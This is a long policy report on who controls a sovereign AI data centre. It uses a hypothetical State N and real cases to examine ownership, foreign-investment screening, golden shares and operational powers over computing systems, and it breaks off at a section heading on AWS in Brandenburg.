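Suppose the cloud company, the chip maker and the model developer all have the same home state, and its government now puts State N's public investment fund on a sanctions list. The machines have not moved, and the fund still owns the building.

If the home state follows American practice, any company in which a listed party owns at least half counts as listed too, so the data centre is covered even if the fund holds it through a subsidiary. The cloud company has to stop running the data centre, and the chip maker ends its support. Governments often allow a few weeks to wind down existing contracts, which the ministries could use to copy out their data. The model developer closes any account that belongs to the fund or its companies, and may well close the ministries' accounts too, to be safe.

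The sanctions reach the data centre because the fund owns it. If the foreign cloud company had bought the machines itself and rented them to the ministries, the fund would have had no part in the service, which might then have kept running under the same sanctions.

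## Ownership, and how foreign-investment screening defines control

Owners normally accept risks such as the sanctions on State N's fund in return for profit and power, but how much of either they get depends on their contracts.

### What an owner can decide

The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that no contract can cover everything that might happen to an asset. The owner decides whatever the contract leaves open, a power they called the residual right of control. If no contract mentions a data centre's waste heat, for example, the owner can sell it to the town's heating network or release it. The owner can usually sell the asset too, and keeps whatever money remains after paying staff, suppliers and lenders. If a company owns the asset, its shareholders appoint directors, who make the decisions that contracts leave open.

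Suppose State N's fund signs a fifteen-year operating contract with the foreign cloud company. The fund receives a fixed rent, and the cloud company keeps everything else that users pay, so any extra profit from a boom in AI goes abroad. The fund may sell the data centre, but only to a buyer that the cloud company accepts and that takes over the contract. The fund still appoints every director of the company that owns the machines, but those directors have few decisions left to make. The contract lets the cloud company choose the customers, the software and the date for replacing chips, and make any other decision reasonably necessary to provide the service.

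That last clause weakens the owner's control the most, because it lets the operator decide anything the contract leaves open. If the health ministry wants 200 chips at once during an epidemic and the contract doesn't mention epidemics, the fund, as owner, would normally decide whether to provide them, but this clause gives that decision to the cloud company.

The fund gets its rights back after fifteen years, though State N's ministers can truthfully say throughout that the country owns all of the assets. If chips last about five years, the fund will then recover a building, a grid connection and the third or fourth set of machines, which the cloud company chose.

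A better contract would let the fund end the arrangement with six months' notice, give public services priority in a shortage and require the cloud company to hand over its operating manuals. As lawyers who review foreign takeovers have long known, the share register therefore shows little about who makes the decisions unless one also reads the contracts.

### How small a stake can count as control in the United States

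In foreign-investment screening, a government reviews foreign purchases and can block them or attach conditions. The U.S. reviewer is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury. The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers*, defines control as the power to decide important matters affecting a business, even if the holder never uses it.

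The regulation, eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, has the details. The power may come from a majority of the votes, but also from a dominant minority, board seats, a special share, "contractual arrangements" or an informal agreement to act together. The important matters include selling the main assets, closing or moving facilities, large spending, ending significant contracts, handling confidential technical information, and appointing or dismissing staff who have access to sensitive technology. The regulation also works through examples:

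| Holding | What comes with it | Control? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% of a partnership | Sole authority over its decisions, as general partner | Yes |
| 7% of the votes | The right to end the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9% of the shares | Vetoes over important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13% of the shares | One of seven board seats and standard minority protections | No |
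| 20% of the shares | A binding promise to stay passive, and two standard protections | No |
| 50% of the votes, split among five foreign investors | An informal arrangement to vote together | Yes |

Control depends on what an investor can do to the business, which is why the 7% holder has it and the 20% holder doesn't. An investor who can end a data centre's electricity contract can shut the data centre down. The standard protections, such as a veto on selling all the assets or a right to buy more shares to avoid dilution, mostly safeguard a small investor's money. CFIUS judges any protection outside the standard list case by case.

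CFIUS can review some deals that don't give a foreign investor control. Section 800.211, which FindLaw publishes, covers investments in American businesses that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Any one of three rights is enough: access to important nonpublic technical information, a board or observer seat (or the right to nominate someone to one), or involvement in substantive decisions other than through voting shares. There is no minimum percentage. Observer seats are presumably included because an observer can still learn sensitive information. According to the rule on govinfo, CFIUS can also review a change in an existing foreign investor's rights, which makes it harder to buy a passive stake and add vetoes later.

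### Britain's separate test for assets

Britain's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* applies to British as well as foreign buyers, so it isn't strictly a foreign-investment law (Ashurst, *UK national security and investment control regime*). Under section 8, a buyer gains control of a company when its shareholding or voting rights rise above 25%, rise above 50%, or reach 75%. The lowest threshold reflects British company law, in which major changes need 75% of the votes cast, so a holder of more than a quarter can block them. A buyer also gains control if its votes can pass or block any class of resolution, or if its rights allow it "materially to influence the policy" of the company, a test with no set percentage.

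Buyers of companies in seventeen sensitive sectors, including AI and data infrastructure, must notify the government before they cross the numerical thresholds. They do not have to notify it if they would gain only material influence, although ministers can still call in the deal for review.

Section 9 of the Act, *Control of assets*, sets a different test for things such as land, equipment and know-how. A person gains control by acquiring a right "in, or in relation to, the asset" that lets them use it, or direct how others use it, more than before. Altering or destroying the asset counts as using it. Ministers applied this test in July 2022, when they issued their first prohibition under the Act and stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company, a deal that involved no shares.

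Read literally, this test fits State N's operating contract. Without buying anything, the cloud company acquires a right in relation to the machines and then directs how others use them. If State N had a copy of the British law, its ministers could review the contract at signing, which they could not do under a law that counted only shares. According to the Cabinet Office's statement on the call-in power, ministers weigh the risks posed by the target, the acquirer and the degree of control. Ministers have said that they expect to call in assets much less often than companies, so the power over contracts is broader in law than in practice.

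### Blocking, forced sale and security agreements

A government that finds a risk can prohibit the deal, order the buyer to sell if the deal is already complete, or allow it with conditions. The work of monitoring these outcomes differs a lot, though no government seems to publish what it spends on each.

A prohibition takes almost no work to monitor, because officials only check that the shares haven't changed hands. The main burden falls on the seller, who loses the sale price, and on the business, which loses an investor. A forced sale takes more work for a while, because officials must check that the buyer is independent and that the old owner hasn't kept a loan, licence or service contract that preserves its influence. If it has, the monitoring continues more or less indefinitely.

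Conditions on a deal need permanent supervision, because they protect the country only to the extent that someone checks compliance. CFIUS sets its conditions in mitigation agreements, and its member departments were monitoring more than 200 of them by the end of 2023. In 2024 it announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for breaching an agreement from its merger with Sprint. In 2020 and 2021, after the merger, T-Mobile had failed to prevent or promptly report unauthorised access to data.

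The strictest American agreements cover defence contractors with foreign owners. Under a special security agreement, the foreign parent has representatives on the board, but outside directors, who are American citizens with security clearances and government approval, outnumber them. A committee of cleared directors and officers handles everything to do with classified information. The American arm of Britain's BAE Systems builds weapons for the Pentagon under such an agreement. Under a proxy agreement, the parent gives up nearly all its votes to cleared Americans and keeps a say only in a few matters, such as selling the company. The regulations on eCFR also exempt some deals involving firms under these agreements from compulsory filing with CFIUS, if the firm holds a valid clearance.

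The contractor pays for most of this. It needs outside directors, a security officer, a technology control plan, and records of visits and electronic messages between it and its parent. The government pays for the inspectors who review it every year. Costs rise as the parent and subsidiary share more services, such as email or payroll.

A foreign-operated data centre would be much harder to wall off in this way. BAE's American factories can build armoured vehicles without its London shareholders entering them, but a cloud company's engineers use the control plane every day. To get the same separation, the cloud company would have to put local staff in charge and give them their own copy of the software, and somebody would have to inspect each update, which is close to what TikTok tried.

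### TikTok and the "operational relationship"

Beijing-based ByteDance bought Musical.ly, a video app aimed at American users, in 2017 and merged it into TikTok. CFIUS opened a review of the purchase two years later, and in August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell. TikTok instead proposed an agreement under which a separate American unit with government-approved directors would hold American users' data on servers run by the US company Oracle, which would also inspect the source code.

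TikTok said it had spent more than $2 billion on this plan, but officials still rejected it. Government lawyers later said in court that this was partly because the code ran to some two billion lines. Oracle had estimated that a review would take three years, and a great deal of new code would have been written by then.

Congress then passed a law in April 2024 that required ByteDance to sell the American business or lose access to app stores and hosting. *TikTok on the Clock* notes that this was unusual because ordinary reviews rely on mitigation agreements. After a sale, foreign owners linked to China or another listed adversary had to hold less than 20%, and the American business could have no continuing "operational relationship" with its former affiliates under Chinese control. The law gave cooperation on the recommendation algorithm, which selects the videos each user sees, as one example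 of such a relationship. Congress had recognised that a buyer could own every share and still depend on Beijing for the algorithm, the most important part of TikTok.

The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, but Trump chose not to enforce it. Attorney General Pam Bondi set out the legal grounds for the promise of non-enforcement in letters to Apple, Google, Oracle and others. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, criticises those grounds as a claim that a president can set aside a foreign-affairs statute.

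The final deal closed in January 2026. ByteDance holds 19.9% of the new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, just under the limit. The lead investors are Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi. Together they hold 45%. Oracle stores the data, and the venture will "retrain, test, and update" the algorithm on American users' data, according to the news report in techyes' *Tiktok deal congress china*. The venture also decides on content moderation. Reuters reported, in a story carried by Hiru News, that ByteDance would keep TikTok's business operations in the United States but cede control of data, content and the algorithm.

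Lawyers disagree about the algorithm because the venture holds it under licence from ByteDance. Before the deal closed, Lawfare, a legal publication, wrote that the deal would probably satisfy the law if ByteDance handed over all the source code once and the American company could then run and change it alone, but would almost certainly break the law if the company kept receiving code from ByteDance.

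In July, the Department of Justice (2026) sided with the administration and called the deal a "qualified divestiture", the law's term for an acceptable sale. It found that the venture works independently of ByteDance and has revised the algorithm. In August, *Rescission of M-23-13* by the White House budget director, Vought (2026), let federal employees use TikTok on government devices again. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) mocks the government's reasoning as a redefinition of "owned".

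Investors in TikTok's competitors had already gone to court in March, and a whistleblower asked to join their case. The *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026) alleges that the deal lets ByteDance and the American unit keep a deep "operational relationship", through which ByteDance can still take data and push propaganda.

Neither side's evidence settles the matter. The Justice Department was answering a narrower question, whether a 2022 ban on TikTok on government devices still applied, and it works for the president who arranged the deal. The plaintiffs stand to gain if TikTok loses. The venture's engineers must have had the algorithm's code to revise it, which counts in favour of the deal. But one revision doesn't prove that the venture can do without ByteDance's next version, and outsiders can't tell who writes that version without reading the licence.

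The dispute is still useful for assessing a sovereign data centre. The ownership condition could be checked with one number, and ByteDance met it by a tenth of a percentage point. The condition about operations is the one that protects users, and whether it is met depends on engineering facts that change with every update.

### Solvinity: a purchase the Dutch blocked

The Netherlands had a simpler case, because the foreign company had not yet bought anything. Solvinity is an Amsterdam firm that runs the platform behind DigiD, the login that Dutch residents use for taxes, benefits and hospital records. In November 2025 Kyndryl, a New York company spun off from IBM, agreed to buy Solvinity for about €100 million. The government would have kept DigiD itself (Kovar, 2026, *Kyndryl-Solvinity Deal Block Signals Growing Acquisition Barriers For US IT Firms*), and only the company running its platform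 would have changed hands.

The Dutch competition authority, ACM, cleared Kyndryl's purchase of Solvinity, having found that customers' worries about digital autonomy were not competition problems. Those worries went to the Investment Screening Bureau (BTI). According to the law firm Houthoff's *Kyndryl/Solvinity* (2026), BTI applies a two-part test under the telecoms law. The purchase must give "relevant influence in the telecommunications sector", and the buyer must have certain risky characteristics, such as close ties to a foreign state. The state secretary for the digital economy, Willemijn Aerdts, held that Kyndryl had such ties, partly because American law can reach data abroad. The reach of American law therefore became a reason to refuse the purchase, although nobody had accused Kyndryl of misconduct.

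Aerdts prohibited the deal on 25 May 2026. She told parliament in a letter (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, 2026) that she had acted because she had serious indications that the parties were about to complete it. It was BTI's first final block since its creation in 2020, according to Prompers and Coleman, two lawyers at Linklaters.

Solvinity and its majority shareholder asked a Rotterdam court to suspend the prohibition. The judge refused on 14 July, mainly because they could wait for the government's review without irreversible harm. But Loyens & Loeff's *Dutch court rejects request to suspend prohibition on public interest concerns* explains that he also held that Aerdts must consider milder measures. Houthoff reports that the judge suggested encrypting all the data and giving the key to the government or a third party.

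The Dutch also feared that Washington could make Kyndryl shut DigiD down, which encryption would not prevent. Kyndryl had gone to parliament to reassure members about the data, but could promise only to do its best, according to Nieuws.nl's *Solvinity-verkoop* (2026).

Kyndryl gave up the purchase in August (Gore-Langton, 2026, *US tech firm drops takeover bid for DigiD operator Solvinity*). Aerdts reviewed her prohibition of the sale in the autumn and upheld it (Telecompaper, *Dutch govt upholds veto on Solvinity sale to Kyndryl after owner's appeal*). On 3 December she told parliament that the company behind Solvinity had gone to court again. The sale would bring the owners a lot of money, but even if they win in court they will need a willing buyer.

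For now, the block has kept DigiD's operator out of American ownership, and the government needs no inspectors to make sure of that.

### Where screening stops

The same case shows that blocking an unsuitable buyer doesn't provide a suitable one. Solvinity still belongs to a British investor, and Britain also has surveillance laws that reach companies abroad. Solvinity's lawyers told the court that the shareholders had offered the company to the Dutch state in early 2025, before looking for other buyers, but the state declined and no Dutch company made an offer, according to Hart van Nederland's *Overheid kreeg kans om DigiD-beheerder te kopen, maar zag daarvan af* (2026).

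The state couldn't easily leave Solvinity either. In the spring three citizens asked a court in The Hague to stop the state from renewing the contract. The state replied that a responsible move to another operator would take six to eight months, and the judge accepted that ending the service earlier carried unacceptable risks, as Techzine's *Court rules Solvinity can keep maintaining Dutch digital identity platform* reports. The state's standard IT terms let it end a contract when control of the supplier changes, but the judge thought the state would probably need Solvinity's cooperation to do so. The government is now preparing a new tender that takes sovereignty and security into account, according to NL Times' *Court* (2026).

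Service contracts mostly escape foreign-investment review. Kyndryl leads a group that is building two data centres for the Dutch defence ministry. Kyndryl and Solvinity argued that this work already gave Kyndryl influence in the sector, so buying Solvinity would add none. The Rotterdam judge disagreed, because the ministry will own the buildings and Kyndryl is only a contractor. That reasoning is sensible for a contractor that leaves after construction, but applied to one that stays to run the machines, it would leave out most of the contractor's influence.

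American law goes a little further, since CFIUS treats a long lease as an acquisition if the tenant makes substantially all the business decisions as if it were the owner. The fifteen-year contract in State N might qualify. A three-year contract that the parties renew four times probably wouldn't, though at the end the cloud company would have run the place for just as long. (Telecom regulators have a wider test, control in fact, which asks who really directs a business.)

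When a foreign company builds its own site from scratch, CFIUS generally has no takeover to review, though it may review the project if the site is near a military base or another sensitive location. If ByteDance had launched TikTok in the United States without buying Musical.ly, CFIUS would have had a much weaker basis for acting, which is one reason a special statute was useful.

Foreign-investment screening can only block an acquisition or attach conditions to its approval, so it is weakest against a supplier who refuses to deal. When a chip maker stops selling or a developer closes an account, nobody acquires anything, and there is no transaction to block.

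State N could still use a British-style review to demand local encryption keys, operating manuals and a short notice period as conditions of approval when the cloud company first seeks the contract. The cloud company can reject those terms and take its engineers elsewhere, so how much State N can demand depends on how many other companies could run the building.

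## Golden shares: a state veto without running the company

Foreign-investment screening gives a government the most bargaining power when someone wants to buy a company. A golden share lets the government keep some of that power after the sale. It is a special share or right that lets a state veto specified company decisions while holding little or no equity. The economics consultancy Oxera (2018) points out that a government can reserve the same rights without holding any shares, so the powers matter more than the share itself.

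A golden share usually lets a government veto a takeover, any foreign holding above a set size, the sale of important assets, the closure of a plant, or a move of the head office abroad. Often the government can also appoint a director, who has one vote among perhaps ten and is useful mainly for finding out what the company is planning.

Margaret Thatcher's government made golden shares common in Britain in the 1980s. When it sold state companies on the stock market, it often kept one special share with a face value of £1 because it worried about who might later buy the companies. ECGI (2026), a corporate governance research network, describes a revival across Europe as governments worry about economic security. For example, Britain took a golden share in Royal Mail when the Czech-based EP Group bought it in April 2025, according to Caixin Global (2026). Royal Mail now needs the government's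 consent to move its headquarters or tax residence abroad.

### Forbidding and compelling

A golden share lets a government block certain changes to a company, but not require improvements. Ministers could refuse if Royal Mail proposed to move its head office from London to Prague, but they cannot veto late deliveries, because these are not proposals submitted for approval. When the postal regulator, Ofcom, fined Royal Mail £21 million in October 2025 for missing its delivery targets, it used its powers under postal law, which do not depend on the golden share.

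A veto is also of little use when a company runs out of money. Britain privatised the nuclear generator British Energy in 1996 and kept a special share. In 2002 electricity prices fell so far that the company could not pay its bills. Ministers could have stopped it from selling a reactor, but they had to lend it up to £650 million to keep the reactors running.

### What the European court allowed

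EU law entitles investors from one member state to buy shares in companies in another, and a minister's veto may deter them. The European Commission therefore took several governments to court. On 4 June 2002 the European Court of Justice ruled against Portugal and France, but in favour of Belgium.

France and Belgium both wanted to keep fuel flowing in a crisis, which the court accepted as a legitimate aim, but they pursued it in different ways. The French state held a golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. According to the law firm WilmerHale (2002), the government had to approve in advance any investor passing a tenth, a fifth or a third of Elf's votes, and any transfer of most of the assets in four subsidiaries. Investors had no published criteria for predicting its decisions.

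*Commission of the European Communities v Kingdom of Belgium* (2002), a European Court of Justice case, concerned a Belgian minister's golden shares in a pipeline company and the gas company Distrigaz. The minister had no say over who bought shares, but the companies had to notify him before they sold or pledged strategic assets such as pipelines. They could go ahead unless he objected within 21 days. Government representatives on the boards could also ask him to overturn decisions that went against national energy policy. He had to give reasons, and the companies could challenge his decisions in court.

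Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, set out the conditions that follow from these rulings. A golden share must serve a genuine public interest that a milder measure could not protect. The rules must treat investors from all member states alike and rest on objective criteria that companies know in advance, and anyone affected must have a right of appeal. Protecting essential supplies in a crisis qualifies as a public interest, but economic policy does not.

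The European Court of Justice ruled against Britain's golden share in the airport company BAA on 13 May 2003. Under the share, BAA needed the government's consent to sell an airport or wind itself up, and the company's articles barred anyone from holding more than 15% of the votes. Britain argued that these restrictions were ordinary company law, since every investor had bought in under the same rules. The court held that the state had written those rules as a public authority when it privatised the airports. Britain had offered no public-interest justification, so the court had nothing to weigh against the restrictions.

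Spain lost its case the same day over its rules for companies including Repsol and Telefónica, as the court announced in *The Court finds against the Spanish and United Kingdom rules* (2003). The judges accepted that telecommunications could be an essential supply, but thought the rules gave Spanish officials too much discretion. A European state could therefore probably justify a golden share in a data centre that serves hospitals, if it followed the Belgian model.

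The Independent's *Court orders Government to abandon golden share in BAA* counted 24 other British companies with similar arrangements. BAA's shares rose by less than 2% on the news, so investors either had expected the ruling or had never thought the veto lowered the company's value much. The Spanish group Ferrovial bought BAA in 2006, a purchase the 15% cap would have prevented.

### U.S. Steel, clause by clause

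The United States took its first golden share in June 2025. President Biden had blocked Japan's Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel, but President Trump allowed the purchase under a national security agreement. The government received one Class G preferred share, which has no economic value. S&P Global quotes David Plotinsky, a former Justice Department official, as saying that it isn't normal for the government to get shares in companies it reviews.

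The vetoes are in U.S. Steel's corporate charter, which Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces. Without written consent, the company may not do any of the following:

| Clause | Decision that needs consent | End date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | Amend the charter | None |
| b | Change its name, leave Pittsburgh or move its legal home out of the United States | None |
| c | Reduce, waive or delay the promised investment | None |
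| d | Close, idle or sell a plant, except for temporary idling or events beyond its control | June 2027 for Granite City, June 2035 for the others |
| e | Fail to follow official recommendations on trade actions | None |
| f | Make a material purchase of an American business that competes with it or its suppliers | None |
| g | Let its average prices over six months fall below 85% of a market index | None |
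| h | Take direct aid from the Japanese government, other than commercial loans and research funding in Japan | None |
| i | Cut employees' base salaries | June 2030 |
| j | Make material changes to its sourcing of raw materials and steel in the United States, unless they benefit the company or its customers | None |

Clauses (c) and (e) are attempts to turn a veto into a duty. A company that may not delay an investment has to make it, in this case about $11 billion. The charter makes any act without consent void. This remedy works well against a sale, because a court can declare that the buyer owns nothing, but it doesn't work against a failure to build a furnace. The government would have to sue to make the company build it, or seek penalties under the security agreement.

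Trump or his designee gives the consent while he is president, and the Treasury and Commerce departments give it under any other president. The White House told the Associated Press that the share belongs to whoever is president, but Spotlight PA (2025) notes that the provision mentions Trump by name. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) delegated the vetoes to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, and appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to the company's board.

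The golden share was first tested within three months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel told the 800 workers at its Granite City plant in Illinois that it would stop operations there in November but keep paying them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the chief executive and said that he wouldn't allow it and that Trump would use the golden share. The company reversed its decision within days, according to Fortune (2025). The White House confirmed in a statement to reporters, carried by TribLive, that the "threat" of the veto had been enough, so nobody had to decide whether the plan fell under clause (d)'s exception for temporary idling.

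Granite City also shows the limits of the power. The plant was rolling steel slabs made elsewhere, because its own blast furnaces were already idle when Nippon Steel took over. Lutnick could keep the rolling line open, but clause (d) gave him no power to restart a furnace. The company announced in December 2025 that it would restart one, citing customer demand.

*Tools of Statecraft* (2026), a *Harvard Law Review* article, defends the arrangement. It argues that ordinary security agreements fix in advance what a company may do, whereas a golden share lets the company argue its case each time and lets the government respond to changing conditions. It also points out that companies have to consent to a golden share. The consent argument is weaker than it looks, since the companies could refuse only by abandoning a deal worth nearly $15 billion.

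The European court objected to the same flexibility that the article praises. U.S. Steel has no published criteria for predicting the government's answer and no deadline after which silence counts as approval. American courts can't review the president's finding that a purchase threatens national security, and according to the article, challenges to the terms of such agreements would probably fail. A similar share in a European company would probably not survive a challenge in the European court.

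### Italy's golden power and China's one per cent

In 2012, after losing at the European Court of Justice, Italy replaced its golden shares with a "golden power", a law that lets the government veto decisions by any company with strategic assets in sectors such as defence, energy and communications, or attach conditions to them. The state does not need to own a share in the company or have a clause in its charter.

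The best-known use concerned Telecom Italia. In 2017 nominees of the French media group Vivendi won most of the company's board seats, although Vivendi held only about 24% of the shares. That autumn the government ordered Telecom Italia to set up a security unit and put a board member with Italian citizenship in charge of it. A second decree required plans to maintain and upgrade the network. Italy could order the company to act, as well as forbid actions, because it was using a statute that allowed fines for disobedience.

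Italy has since extended the golden power to some supply contracts. Companies need clearance to buy 5G equipment from suppliers outside the EU, and in 2020 the government stopped the operator Fastweb from buying Huawei equipment for the core of its 5G network. The extension closes part of the gap in ordinary screening, which mostly doesn't cover service contracts.

China uses very small stakes to gain influence over internet companies. In 2020 a state-backed investor paid about 10.7 million yuan for 1% of the main operating company of Weibo, a social network. The investor received one of three board seats and a veto over some decisions about content and future financing. In 2021 another state investor took 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing, and Wu Shugang, an official who had worked in propaganda, joined its three-person board. According to Techdirt, TikTok maintains that this stake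 concerns only ByteDance's Chinese business.

An official with one vote in three can't outvote the other directors, but they would be unwise to ignore him, because the state he represents licenses the company's apps and can close them. In 2018, before the state held any such share, a Chinese regulator ordered ByteDance to shut down a popular joke app permanently, and the company obeyed. The board seat probably gives Beijing earlier information and a quieter way to object, but most of its influence over the company comes from its power to license and close apps.

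### State N keeps one share

Suppose State N's fund now sells the data-centre company, machines included, to private investors and keeps one golden share. The government has written a generous list of vetoes into the company's charter. What it can stop depends on who makes the decision:

| Event | Who decides | Can State N stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investors sell the company to a rival state's fund | The investors | Yes |
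| The company ships its chips to a site abroad | The company | Yes |
| The company closes the site to sell the land | The company | Yes |
| The company signs a poor operating contract | The company | Yes |
| The operator leaves | The operator | No |
| A software or export licence expires | The supplier or its home state | No |
| The model developer closes the ministries' accounts | The developer | No |

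The vetoes bind the data-centre company and its shareholders, but not the operator, chip maker or model developer, which have their own charters. Brazil met a similar limit with the aircraft maker Embraer, in which it has a golden share that can block takeovers and joint ventures, according to the Atlantic Council. In 2019 Brazil's government agreed to let Boeing buy most of Embraer's commercial jet business. Boeing withdrew in April 2020, and the golden share gave Brazil no way to hold it to the deal.

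A golden share gives State N even less control over an expired licence. If the control plane stops working because its vendor has not renewed the licence, the data-centre company has made no decision that State N could veto. The veto on closure would still apply, so the owners would have to keep the data centre open even though customers couldn't use its machines. If the owners then went bankrupt, State N would face the same choice Britain faced with British Energy.

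The golden share is more useful before the operating contract is signed. State N could then veto any contract without a six-month handover, or any software that stops working if the vendor stops responding. But it would have to do so when nothing has gone wrong and the company is impatient to open.

### A golden share in the model developer

A veto over the developer's own decisions would be more useful to State N. If the developer needed State N's consent to end service in the country, it could no longer cut the country off for commercial reasons. It would still have to obey an order from its home state to end service, because a company's charter doesn't excuse it from sanctions or export controls.

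State N would struggle to get such a right anyway. Governments usually get golden shares when they have something to give in return, such as the company itself at privatisation, permission for a deal, or money. State N never owned the developer and can't approve or block its domestic mergers. It could offer to invest, but if the developer were American, special rights for a foreign government would make a CFIUS review likely, and CFIUS could require State N to give up the veto as a condition of keeping the shares.

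The developer's home state is far better placed, and the idea of public stakes in AI companies has gone quite far in Washington. The Trump administration has taken equity in more than a dozen companies, according to the American Action Forum, a free-market think tank. One is the chipmaker Intel, in which the government holds 9.9%, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*. The government has no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. But it can buy another 5% at a fixed price if Intel's share of its own chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%, which discourages a sale without forbidding it.

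OpenAI has discussed giving the government a 5% stake, according to the Financial Times report in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants the other leading developers to do the same. An ordinary 5% holding would bring dividends and 5% of the votes, too few to block anything alone. Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, asks which of these schemes spread AI's profits and which strengthen public oversight. Altman's would mainly spread profits unless the shares came with special rights.

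Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 is the most ambitious of these plans. According to its summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue would hand over half their equity as a one-time tax. A seven-member commission, with at most four members from one party, would use the votes from those shares to block harmful decisions and to "push for policies" that help Americans. Half the votes can block any ordinary resolution, and would usually be enough to pass one, because some other shareholders wouldn't vote or would side with the commission. So the fund could also make companies act, which the holder of a golden share generally can't do.

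The American Action Forum objects that putting federal representatives with one agenda on the boards of competing companies could lead those companies to coordinate, even though the bill forbids them to. According to Roll Call (2026), the bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress.

None of these plans would give State N a say. The commission's goals would include the welfare of workers and public safety, but not foreign customers' access. A golden share like the one in U.S. Steel might even make State N's position worse. The US government can already restrict technology exports, but it normally needs a legal basis and a published rule or an order to the company. With a golden share in the developer, an official could stop a contract with State N by phone.

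A few other governments could seek golden shares in developers based in their countries. France might demand special rights in the Paris company Mistral if a foreign buyer made an offer. Mistral's models are capable but trail the best American ones, so these rights would protect France's access to a good model, but France would still need an American company's agreement to use a frontier one.

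## Operational control: who can run, stop and change the computing system

Operational control is the ability to manage the system without anyone else's consent. In practice it consists of seven powers, which several parties usually share. A golden share can't keep an operator at work, because the operator can leave without the state's consent.

### Seven powers and who holds them

An identity service controls who can use the system. When a ministry clerk logs in, the service checks the password and issues a token, a piece of signed data that the machines accept for a limited time, often an hour. The ministry's administrators can remove the clerk, but the operator can disable the ministry's whole account. Everyone in the ministry, including the administrators, then loses access once their tokens expire.

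A program called a scheduler allocates machines. It keeps a list of free chips and a queue of jobs, and applies rules about who goes first. The operator writes those rules. A customer with a contract for 200 chips gets them only when the scheduler assigns them.

Operators usually keep encryption keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that use a key without revealing it. Large cloud companies also let customers keep the master key in their own device, which the cloud service has to contact whenever it unlocks a file. A ministry with such a device can switch it off to make its files in the cloud unreadable.

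The manufacturer and the operator each control part of the update process. Modern chips run only firmware that carries the manufacturer's digital signature, so nobody else can write a working update. The operator decides when to install updates. Refusing one keeps out unwanted changes but leaves known security holes open.

Inspection depends on logs. The operator can see the logs for the whole system, while a customer normally sees only those for its own account. Cruzes treats this visibility as the starting point of operational sovereignty, because staff who can't observe a system can't make sound decisions about it.

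Repairs need technicians, spare parts and diagnostic software, which usually come from the operator and the manufacturer. Large AI clusters break down often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 1,024 chips would have a fault roughly every two days, though a restart fixes many of them.

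Nearly every party involved can shut the system down. The operator can do it remotely through a small management computer in each server, which works even when the server is off. The electricity company can cut the power, and the host state can send in the police. Running the system is much harder because it requires all the other powers at once.

The operator uses most of these powers through the control plane, which S&P Global calls the most important component for sovereignty. It sees two ways to secure the control plane. Trusted local staff can run it, or the state can acquire the technical means to check and limit what it does. The second way needs fewer staff, but it failed with TikTok, whose code changed faster than Oracle could have reviewed it.

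### The withdrawal test

The withdrawal test measures what still runs, and for how long, after an outside party stops providing its service. The tester first names one company and decides how it leaves. A company that gives six months' notice does far less damage than one that leaves overnight, and one that uses its logins to wipe the machines before leaving does the most. The tester then ends the service, on paper or in a real exercise, and records what fails at once, within weeks and within a year. Finally, the tester estimates how long a replacement would take. If the staff can replace a service before its loss does serious harm, the state can probably accept the dependence.

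Suppose State N's site is as it was when it first opened, with the state's fund owning the building and the chips, except that the foreign cloud company now runs it on control software licensed from another foreign firm. Suppose also that each supplier leaves overnight but does no deliberate damage.

| Who withdraws | Fails at once | Fails within weeks | Fails within a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
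| Cloud operator | Logins, scheduling, support | Anything that needs a repair or a new certificate | Applications built on the operator's own databases and tools |
| Chip maker | Nothing | Technical support and replacement of faulty chips | Security of the firmware; support for some new models |
| Software licensor | Nothing, unless the software checks its licence constantly | New or restarted machines, once the licence lapses | Security of the control software |

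The operator's departure does the most immediate harm but is the easiest to repair. As in the case of the soldiers, local engineers could probably wipe the servers and have them working again within weeks. Moving the ministries' applications would take longer. S&P Global warns that software tied to a cloud company's own services can be difficult or impossible to move, even when the hardware is interchangeable.

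Certificates are digital documents that let one machine prove its identity to another. Since March 2026, industry rules have limited the certificates that web browsers accept to a lifetime of 200 days. If nobody in State N can renew them, working servers start to reject each other's connections as the certificates expire.

If the chip maker leaves, almost nothing changes for months. At the 5% annual failure rate assumed earlier, about 970 of the 1,024 chips would still work after a year. State N would mainly lose access to the next generation of chips.

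The effect of losing the licensor depends on the terms of the licence. Under a permanent licence, the software keeps working and only the updates stop. Many firms now sell subscriptions instead. VMware's vSphere, for example, is a common program for dividing servers into virtual machines. When its licence expires, the virtual machines already running continue, but staff can't restart any that stop. State N would lose a few machines with every fault, and a single power cut would stop the whole site.

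The three suppliers could also leave together if they share a home state that imposes sanctions. The local engineers would then have to replace the operator without the chip maker's help or the licensor's software. State N should therefore also run the test against each home state, which will usually give a worse result than testing any single company.

### A separate regional cloud: AWS in Brandenburg

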